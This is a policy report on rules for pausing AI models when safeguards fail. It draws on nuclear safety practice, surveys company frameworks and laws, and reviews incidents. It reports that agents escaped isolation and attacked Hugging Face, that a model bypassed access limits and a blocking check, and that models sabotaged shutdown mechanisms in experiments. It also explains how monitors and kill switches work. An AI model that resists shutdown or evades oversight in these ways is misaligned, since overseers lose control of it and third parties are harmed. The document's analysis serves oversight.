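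One useful test is to send real traffic to the fallback at a quiet hour. This might show that the weaker model's servers can handle only a tenth of the normal load, or that hospital staff have forgotten how to do the work by hand. Developers can require customers to maintain backups, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that some customers will not comply and others will build inadequate ones. If no fallback can work, the protection has to come before the agent acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and independent review before an agent takes an action that nobody can repair.

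### A model rule in six parts

The following rule and its figures are invented for illustration. The rule adapts the elements of a reactor's technical specifications to a chat service with a misuse classifier.

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The classifier checks fewer than 999 of every 1,000 answers; or it blocks fewer than 90 of 100 dangerous test requests; or someone has changed the model, the classifier or the routing since the last test |
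| Default under uncertainty | Staff treat traffic as unprotected unless they can show that the classifier covers it |
| Clock | Staff have 30 minutes from the alert to move unprotected traffic to the fallback. Critical customers on an approved list may keep the full service for up to 72 hours while someone watches their accounts |
| Authority | The duty manager can order the fallback alone. Nobody, including the chief executive, can end it before the service meets the restart criterion |
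| Fallback | A weaker model without tools, which the company has shown gives little useful help with weapons or hacking. Staff test the switch with live traffic every three months |
| Restart criterion | Staff know the cause. The classifier checks every answer and blocks at least 95 of 100 dangerous test requests of each type. An engineer from another team repeats the test |

Each trigger is a fact that staff can check, as in a reactor's specifications. The last trigger covers the unproven safeguard. The restart criterion requires a higher score than the trigger, to keep the service from switching repeatedly between the two models when the classifier's score hovers around 90.

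Thirty minutes would be far too long for an agent that trades shares. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues cite this case to explain why some responses must be automatic. For slower failures, they mention the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

The model rule allows only the duty manager to stop the system, partly because a stop command can be an attack. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company that wants to let more people stop its systems must therefore be able to verify their identities.

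### From the first alert to the restart

Suppose the service answers 10 million requests a day, and 8 percent of them have a file attached. At 2 p.m. on Monday, engineers update the routing software, and requests with attachments begin to bypass the classifier. The engineers rerun the test because the routing has changed, but none of the 100 test requests has an attachment. The classifier blocks 96 of them, so the engineers leave the update in place.

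The main dashboard shows the share of checked requests that the classifier blocks, normally 1 in 10,000. This figure does not change, because requests that bypass the classifier are counted as neither checked nor blocked. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, a daily count shows only 92 classifier results for every 100 answers, and the duty manager receives an alert. By then about 800,000 requests have gone unchecked, including perhaps 80 that the classifier would normally have blocked.

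Someone suggests that the counting program is broken, as it was last year. Company policy requires a classifier to be in place, and one is, so the manager could wait until morning. Under the model rule, she treats the gap as real and has until 2:30 to act. At 2:20, an engineer who has looked at 5,000 of the unchecked requests reports that every one had an attachment. The manager moves requests with attachments to the weaker model. She keeps the other 92 percent on the full service, because the classifier is checking those requests and Monday's test is still valid for them. If the engineer had found no pattern, the manager would have moved all requests to the weaker model.

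The engineers expect to finish the repair by 4 p.m. If they do, only five or six more requests that the classifier would have blocked are likely to get through, so it seems reasonable to leave attachments on the full service until then, as policy would allow. But the update has also changed the format of the files, and the classifier can't read them. At 4 p.m. the engineers ask for two more hours, and at 6 p.m. they ask for another two. They finish the repair at 4 p.m. on Wednesday. If the manager had granted each extension, about 86 such requests would have got through between her first chance to act and the end of the repair.

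On Tuesday evening, an engineer proposes restoring the old routing, which would take five minutes and which policy also allows. Under the model rule, the old version must meet the restart criterion too, so he first tries it on a copy of the service. The classifier checks every request again, but a security flaw that Monday's update had fixed also returns, and one customer can open another's files. The company keeps the new routing and the fallback.

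A hospital that uses attachments to summarise patients' letters keeps the full service because it is on the approved list. There is a small risk that an attacker has taken over one of its accounts, so someone at the company watches the hospital's accounts for unusual activity. The exemption expires at 2 p.m. on Friday.

Once the classifier can read the files, staff run Monday's and Tuesday's unchecked requests through it, although company policy doesn't require this. It flags 83 requests. The model had refused most of these, and many of the others were harmless, but three users had received real help with breaking into computer networks. The company closes their accounts and warns the likely targets, but it cannot take back the answers.

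By Wednesday afternoon the classifier is checking every request in a trial, and policy would let the company restore the full service. But the restart criterion also requires a test on dangerous requests with attachments, and the classifier blocks only 88 of 100. The engineers adjust it, and by 9 p.m. it blocks 95. A colleague from another team repeats the test and gets the same result. The company restores the full service to a tenth of the affected users overnight and to the rest at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

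For almost 43 hours, most people who attached a file got a worse answer than usual. In return, the company kept about 86 requests away from an unprotected model, about three of which might have given an attacker real help. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much harm those answers could do, as in the calculation of the stopping threshold. The rule also failed for the whole first day, because nobody had thought to include an attachment in the test.

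### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, and they use them to calculate how long a plant can run without one. An AI company has no comparable records. Its classifier may be only a few weeks old, and attackers change their methods when it blocks them, so last year's failure rate may be a poor guide to this year's. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers with nuclear operators, and acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. The 30 minutes and 95 test requests in the model rule are therefore based on judgement rather than calculation.

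Backup safeguards may also be less independent in AI. Many faults affect only one of a plant's two diesel generators, but a phrase that gets past a classifier may also get past the model's refusal training, particularly if the company trained both on similar examples. The company can't count refusal training as an independent backup until it has tested the model against the attacks that the classifier missed.

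Software is usually much easier to stop than a nuclear reactor. A company can switch a chat service to another model in minutes, whereas a reactor takes hours to shut down. The company can also test a repair on a copy of the service, but a power station has no spare reactor for this. These differences favour short stops, so AI companies have less excuse than nuclear plants for running for days with a failed safeguard.

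Restarting can still be slow if the company needs new evidence. After a US government order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a related model from all users. Perez reports that the company trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Simply switching the models back on would have taken far less than 19 days. Perez adds that current laws on stopping AI systems contain almost nothing about this kind of staged return.

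An AI agent may also act to prevent its own shutdown, which a reactor cannot do. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so they could finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers designed those situations to provoke the behaviour. In a test with more realistic tasks, the rate was about 16 percent, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Even so, a company cannot rely on asking the agent to stop. The company has to control the agent's passwords, accounts and network connections from outside, where the agent cannot change them.

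AI researchers have already borrowed other practices from nuclear power, including the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers mostly use it to justify releasing a model, whereas engineers in older industries maintain it from the first design until the system is retired. A company that stops updating its safety case after release will have trouble noticing when a routing update has made the evidence out of date. The paper also objects to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument has to change with the system. This objection applies to the model rule too, since its fixed numbers would need revising whenever the company changed the service.

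Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power for rules on documentation and liability. They cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, officials and companies in Japan had overlooked uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. An AI company could do the same with the six-part rule by choosing test requests that its classifier is sure to block.

The case for applying the conservative decision rule to a running model still rests on analogy. The analogy is strongest for the burden of proof, because a manager can ask for evidence that a classifier works without knowing how often classifiers fail. It is weakest for time limits. A 72-hour limit for a diesel generator reflects long experience with diesel generators, and an AI company that copied the number would not have comparable experience to justify it.

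## What have AI developers and lawmakers committed to when a safeguard fails?

In August 2026, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for staff to respond when its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert about a model in its research systems. If they can't establish in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The length of any such limit has to rest on judgement. Most other published commitments concern what a developer must do before it releases a model, and the American state laws mainly add a duty to report accidents. Few of them cover the hours when a safeguard is in doubt and the model is still running.

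### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The rule appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolation during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

Monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a *token*, a word or part of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, any written reasoning, and the order of events. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting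 the behaviour. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and a second period of 30 minutes begins. The teams can let the activity continue if they "conclusively determine" in that time that the alert is a false positive. If they are still unsure by then, they are expected to pause the activity.

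Suppose an agent in a training run starts collecting passwords at 2 p.m. and the detectors notice at 2:05. If OpenAI meets its aim, the teams get an alert by 2:35. At 3:05 one engineer thinks the agent was only testing a login page that was part of its task, but another isn't sure. The run stops because nobody has ruled out that the agent did something wrong.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the sample scheme in "Deployment Corrections" left a model running until analysts had confirmed the alert. Unlike the dissenters at the NRC, the engineer who is unsure at 3:05 doesn't have to predict an accident.

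OpenAI's rule and a rule that requires proof of danger give different results only when staff can't resolve an alert in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the teams receive 100 alerts. Within 30 minutes they show that 70 are false and 10 are real, but they remain unsure about 20, of which 4 later prove real. OpenAI's rule stops 30 activities. A rule that required proof would stop 10 and leave 4 real breaches running. OpenAI's rule stops those four by making 20 extra pauses, 16 of them needless, so it is worthwhile if an unchecked breach does more than five times the harm of a pause. Pausing a training run mainly delays the work and leaves computers idle, because engineers can usually resume from a saved copy. A breach of another company's systems could easily do more than five times that harm.

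The teams that receive the alert also make the decision, so they don't have to find an executive first. However, one of them is the research team, which may strongly want its run to continue, and the August post doesn't specify what happens when the teams disagree. The wording is also less strict than that of a reactor's licence. OpenAI "expects" a pause, describes the arrangement as its current implementation, and names no penalty for missing the deadline. In September, staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run in which an agent had reached the internet.

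The post gives no criterion for restarting an activity paused under the rule. OpenAI does say that when it restarted research after the July attack, it reviewed each suspended job separately and required changes to some before they could resume. That procedure is sensible, but it leaves the standard of evidence to whoever reviews the job.

### Which activities does the rule cover?

The monitoring requirement applies when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluation or during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. For Astra, OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use.

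Read literally, that extension would include customers' use of Astra, but the August post is about research and development. The rule would be little help to the duty manager with the half-working classifier. Her customers use a chat model without tools, and her evidence is a low test score rather than a violation of a security boundary. A chat model can give someone dangerous instructions without crossing any boundary that this system monitors.

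The rule also depends on an alert, so if an agent gets past both the detectors and the investigators, the countdown never starts. The August post has no equivalent of the nuclear rule on overdue tests, so it doesn't cover a monitor that is running but unproven.

Outside evaluators may supply some of the missing evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, will assess OpenAI's monitoring, with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. A poor result would show that an absence of alerts is little reassurance, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether to stop anything.

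### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to stop it. The system is central because OpenAI's research jobs run on many different programs that researchers often rewrite, so a stop command built into each program would be unreliable.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, the program requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the program sends this number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which then refuses all later requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engine temporarily stores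 earlier permissions instead of checking permission for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

In the example of the stolen passwords, 65 minutes passed between the agent's first suspicious action and the deadline for a decision. Removing the last 35 seconds would shorten the whole response by less than 1 percent. Faster detection and human decisions would save far more time. Cutting off the model's output also may not stop a program that an agent has already started on another computer.

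Control Room has a stricter default than the 30-minute rule. If the service fails, the engine refuses every request, so research jobs stop even though nobody has detected a problem with them. Engineers call this design *fail-closed*. It resembles the default shutdown rule for reactors, but it acts in seconds and needs no human decision.

It doesn't cover the models that customers use. According to Raj, OpenAI says its systems for serving customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down. A conservative decision rule requires the ability to withdraw a model, but staff also need to know when they must do so.

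### A review before each new stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the wider safety process that includes these controls. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. It relies on four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring it.

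In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically pages the security team and stops the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's post. Staff don't get 30 minutes to argue that the alert may be false, because the trigger is a factual matter, like whether a diesel generator started.

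Internal deployment is riskier in one respect, because the model is no longer isolated. Employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in public deployments.

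Before releasing a model externally, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and outsiders test its most capable models. Staff also review alerts from internal use, which is evidence that an ordinary pre-release check lacks. After release, the company blocks some requests as they arrive and investigates suspicious users later, sometimes by comparing several accounts.

Like other release gates, these reviews require justification for moving a model forward, but not for keeping a released model in service.

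OpenAI has begun to apply the same burden to work already under way. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases a long-term aspiration, because each more capable model may behave in new ways. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. Given the September paper, these safety cases may be much less rigorous than the ones nuclear operators prepare.

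OpenAI's policy is to investigate safeguard failures, even if no one was harmed, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication, and that the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, settles disagreements. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an early set of disclosures. These disclosures help outsiders judge whether OpenAI follows its rules, but they usually come after the company has decided whether to stop or continue a deployment.

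### What do the main company frameworks require?

The August and November rules add to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains its two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development.

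OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges. That promise would apply to the duty manager's failing classifier, but it doesn't require a pause or specify how long she could leave the service running during the reassessment. OpenAI may also relax its requirements, subject to several conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

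Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, came close to a rule for failed safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required protection in place, it would use temporary measures, such as sending some topics to a less capable model. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one until the protection was ready. Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

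Anthropic added a different kind of delay, which it calls experimental, on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. The wait doesn't depend on an alarm or failed test, so staff don't have to argue about whether the model is dangerous before it begins. It gives people time to look for evidence that the model is safe, but it ends after two weeks whether or not they find any.

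The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one, a governance body within the company must accept a safety case before general release. After release, the company updates the safety case as it learns about new attacks and threats, and it may strengthen the safeguards. A drop in a classifier's score would be a good reason for such an update, but the framework sets no deadline for finishing it.

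Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 focuses even more on release. If a model reaches the high-risk level, Meta does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical, Meta stops development. This emphasis makes sense because Meta publishes model weights and can't recall the copies.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 does address a model that is already running. The company would temporarily shut a system down if it determined that letting it run would "materially and unjustifiably" make a catastrophe more likely. The commitment to a full shutdown is unusually direct, but the burden of proof is on stopping. In the password example, the engineers would have had to establish at 3:05 that the agent was making a catastrophe more likely, and the run would have continued while they looked for evidence.

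| Commitment | Trigger | Default under uncertainty | Clock | Who decides | Restart or release criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30-minute rule | Alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary | Pause | 30 minutes from the alert | Safety, security and research teams | None stated |
| OpenAI, automatic stop | A monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet | Stop | Immediate | Automatic | Not fixed in advance |
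| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Do not deploy; at Critical, safeguards also apply to development | None | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier | Do not use it to improve later models | 14 days | Automatic | The 14 days have passed |
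| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a critical capability level | Do not release | None | Internal governance body | Accepted safety case |
| Meta | Model reaches high or critical risk | Do not release; at critical risk, stop development | None | Senior leadership | Risk reduced to moderate |
| xAI | Finding that continued running makes catastrophe materially more likely | Keep running | None | Company | A more targeted response is ready |

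The table omits version 3 of Anthropic's policy because it relies on periodic risk reports rather than a trigger and a response. The entries that set a deadline date from 2026. The older frameworks start from what a model can do, which a company usually learns in planned tests before release, but a safeguard can fail at any time and for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

### Which laws can stop a model?

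Companies can rewrite voluntary policies, but laws have made some of their commitments harder to abandon, and several developers now publish a second document to comply with those laws. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet European and Californian rules. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its sources of evidence include monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate framework for California's law.

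The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act treats *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. "Reason to think" is a lower standard than proof of harm. National authorities can also order these steps and set a deadline of up to 15 working days.

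These duties for high-risk systems would fit the case of a failed safeguard well, but they are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that legislators had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most chatbots would not count as high-risk.

Under the Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, described as having *systemic risk*, must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2026.

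A provider can also offer its own measures, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This can produce a sensible restriction quickly, but it can also replace a stop with untested measures, as FirstEnergy's offer did at Davis-Besse.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to develop, offer or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. Since "using" a model includes continuing to use it, this is the closest legal text to a conservative decision rule. But each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta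 declined.

Under the code, a company must send the regulator a first report within 2 days of learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines cover only reporting, so a company could meet all of them and leave the model running, as long as it still judged the risk acceptable.

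California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not give any official the power to order a developer to withdraw a model.

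Critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody is hurt. The duty manager's failing classifier would not qualify, because she knows of no harm and the model has not deceived anyone. Her company would not have to report it under this part of the law while deciding whether to continue.

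SB 53 could still support a stopping rule indirectly. If a company wrote into its published framework that staff must pause after 30 minutes of uncertainty, ignoring the deadline could violate state law. The company could later delete the rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company could use this to bind itself, but the legal risk also gives its lawyers a reason to keep precise deadlines out of the framework. OpenAI published its SB 53 framework in May, about three months before it announced the 30-minute rule.

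New York's *RAISE Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner, but it does not apply while a developer is still unsure whether an incident has occurred. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, that uncertainty would lead to a pause.

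| Law or code | Main duty after a failure | Time limit | Can an official compel a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Immediately | Yes, once the duties apply |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Reduce the risk and report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, the Commission can require withdrawal on pain of a fine |
| EU code of practice | Restrict or withdraw if necessary to keep risk acceptable; report | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Only through the AI Act |
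| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | 72 hours | No |

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed it with President Trump. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. These assessments could reveal that a safeguard has stopped working, but the accord is voluntary, and nobody can use it to force a company to act on the findings.

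American authorities can also intervene through federal orders and lawsuits. The federal order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June came before the accord and did not depend on either state's law. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may change how a company behaves in future, but it is far too slow to stop a model when a classifier fails.

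In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a more direct measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. It has not become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders and for risk assessments that cover models in internal use, Scripps News reports. His proposals would produce more evidence about whether to stop a model, but a company would still need its own rule for deciding what to do while that evidence is incomplete.

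## What did AI developers do when their safeguards failed?

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic stopped, withdrew or rolled back something in at least seven cases after a safeguard failed. Both 2025 cases involved public chatbots. In most of the 2026 cases, the companies stopped training, testing or internal use, and customers could still use the companies' products. The companies supplied nearly all the dates and explanations, and outsiders have checked only a few.

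### Two public chatbots in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company said these ratings had weakened another training signal that had limited flattery.

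Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its formal tests and a trial with some users had gone well, and it had no test for flattery. Like the NRC dissenters, who could not produce a forecast, the testers had doubts but no bad score to support them. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and promised to let such impressions block future releases, even if the figures look good.

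The company acted faster once the model was in use. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. A rollback suited this failure because a recent change had caused it.

OpenAI made the prudent choice to withdraw a flattering model, even though its main policy on severe risks did not require it to. The case is less informative about the burden of proof, because users' complaints had already provided plenty of evidence.

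xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update brought some old instructions back into effect, and Grok began to echo extremist views in users' posts. Some of its replies praised Hitler. According to xAI's apology of 12 July, staff noticed on the morning of 8 July and started to investigate. The bot went on posting until xAI switched off its public replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. People could still use Grok privately, and xAI launched a new version, Grok 4, the next day. It removed the old instructions before restoring the public replies.

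Here the evidence of danger was public, but the bot ran for several more hours. Under a conservative decision rule, xAI would have switched off the replies in the morning, before looking for the cause. Probably few people depended on a chatbot's public jokes and comments, so stopping them would have done little harm.

### An internal model that OpenAI paused and brought back

In 2026, OpenAI caught a failure in a model that had not yet reached any customers. The model, built to work for very long periods without supervision, had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some employees began to use it.

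In one task, the model was told to post its results only on OpenAI's Slack. After about an hour, it got around the limits on outside access and posted them on a public website for programmers. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers and got around a check that had blocked its first attempt. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company doesn't give dates for the incidents or the pause, so its response time is unknown.

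OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several outside developers had already used the idea in their own contest entries. The idea was a harmless improvement to a training method, but the pause could not have taken back a dangerous one either.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, the company reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

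One of the misses was a command that would have ended every program the model had permission to end on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. That may be minor on a research computer, but a severity rating that took the timeout into account would partly reflect luck.

OpenAI was right to want evidence before it let employees use the model again, but its standard for that evidence was weaker. The company compared the new safeguards with the old ones and did not report a pass mark set beforehand. When a monitor pauses a session, the user can decide that the alarm was false and continue, so the decision falls to the person who most wants the work finished.

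OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its investigators found that agents in a separate set of evaluations had attacked Hugging Face.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes a timeline. Press reports on the company's longer technical report describe several decisions that the summary omits.

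| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | No stop reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents | Decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity had caused an outage on a shared internal service | Fixed the known weaknesses, then resumed evaluations |
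| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of passwords and permissions | Began to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20–21 July | The agents had carried out the attack | Notified Hugging Face and told the public |

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May. The company began to stop the runs 54 days later, which was 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

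Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June the staff on call concluded that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, after responders had found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. Like the second vote on Davis-Besse, this decision put the burden of proof on the case for stopping. If the staff had instead needed to show that it was safe to continue, they would have had to explain how agents that were supposed to be isolated could leave each other messages, and what else the agents could reach. They would not have needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to do this.

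The staff also had little other protection once isolation failed. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Its existing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not cover these evaluations. A reactor's deadline shortens as more of its power sources fail. By analogy, losing isolation in these tests called for a much shorter deadline than losing it in a service with every other safeguard running.

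On 5 July, OpenAI treated the outage as a security incident. Its team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the affected service. Although these steps were good evidence that the known faults were gone, they were poor evidence that the isolation would hold, because the same agents were still working on the same kind of task and had already found more than one way around it. OpenAI's timeline lists both the finished rebuild and the agents' return to the internet under 8 July.

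The people in charge on 5 July did not understand why the message board mattered, though another team had seen it in use in late May. Similarly, the officials who launched *Challenger* had not heard about the engineers' objections. A duty to prove safety gives the people in charge a reason to ask other teams what they have seen, though it does not guarantee that the information reaches them. Under the actual arrangement, they could close the incident once they had fixed the problems they knew about.

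OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Its technical report says that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should" have. The company has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the safeguards were off because the company had intended the models to stay inside their test area.

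Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, as it did at Davis-Besse. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed correctly. But it doesn't take hindsight to see the failure to connect the May observations with the July outage, or to find the events of 17 July odd. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI approached Hugging Face that day as a worried customer. OpenAI's agents had regained access to the internet nine days earlier.

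### What did OpenAI stop after the attack?

OpenAI began to stop the evaluation on 19 July and quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage. It also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the new environments, so research that might prevent another attack was delayed less.

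The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, 40 days after the alert. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experiments remained on hold.

Astra had taken no part in the attack, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on it until the work met stricter security controls. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra was dangerously good at hacking, which it did not confirm until 1 September, but it paused the work because it could not rule the danger out. It held the largest training run on similar grounds, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

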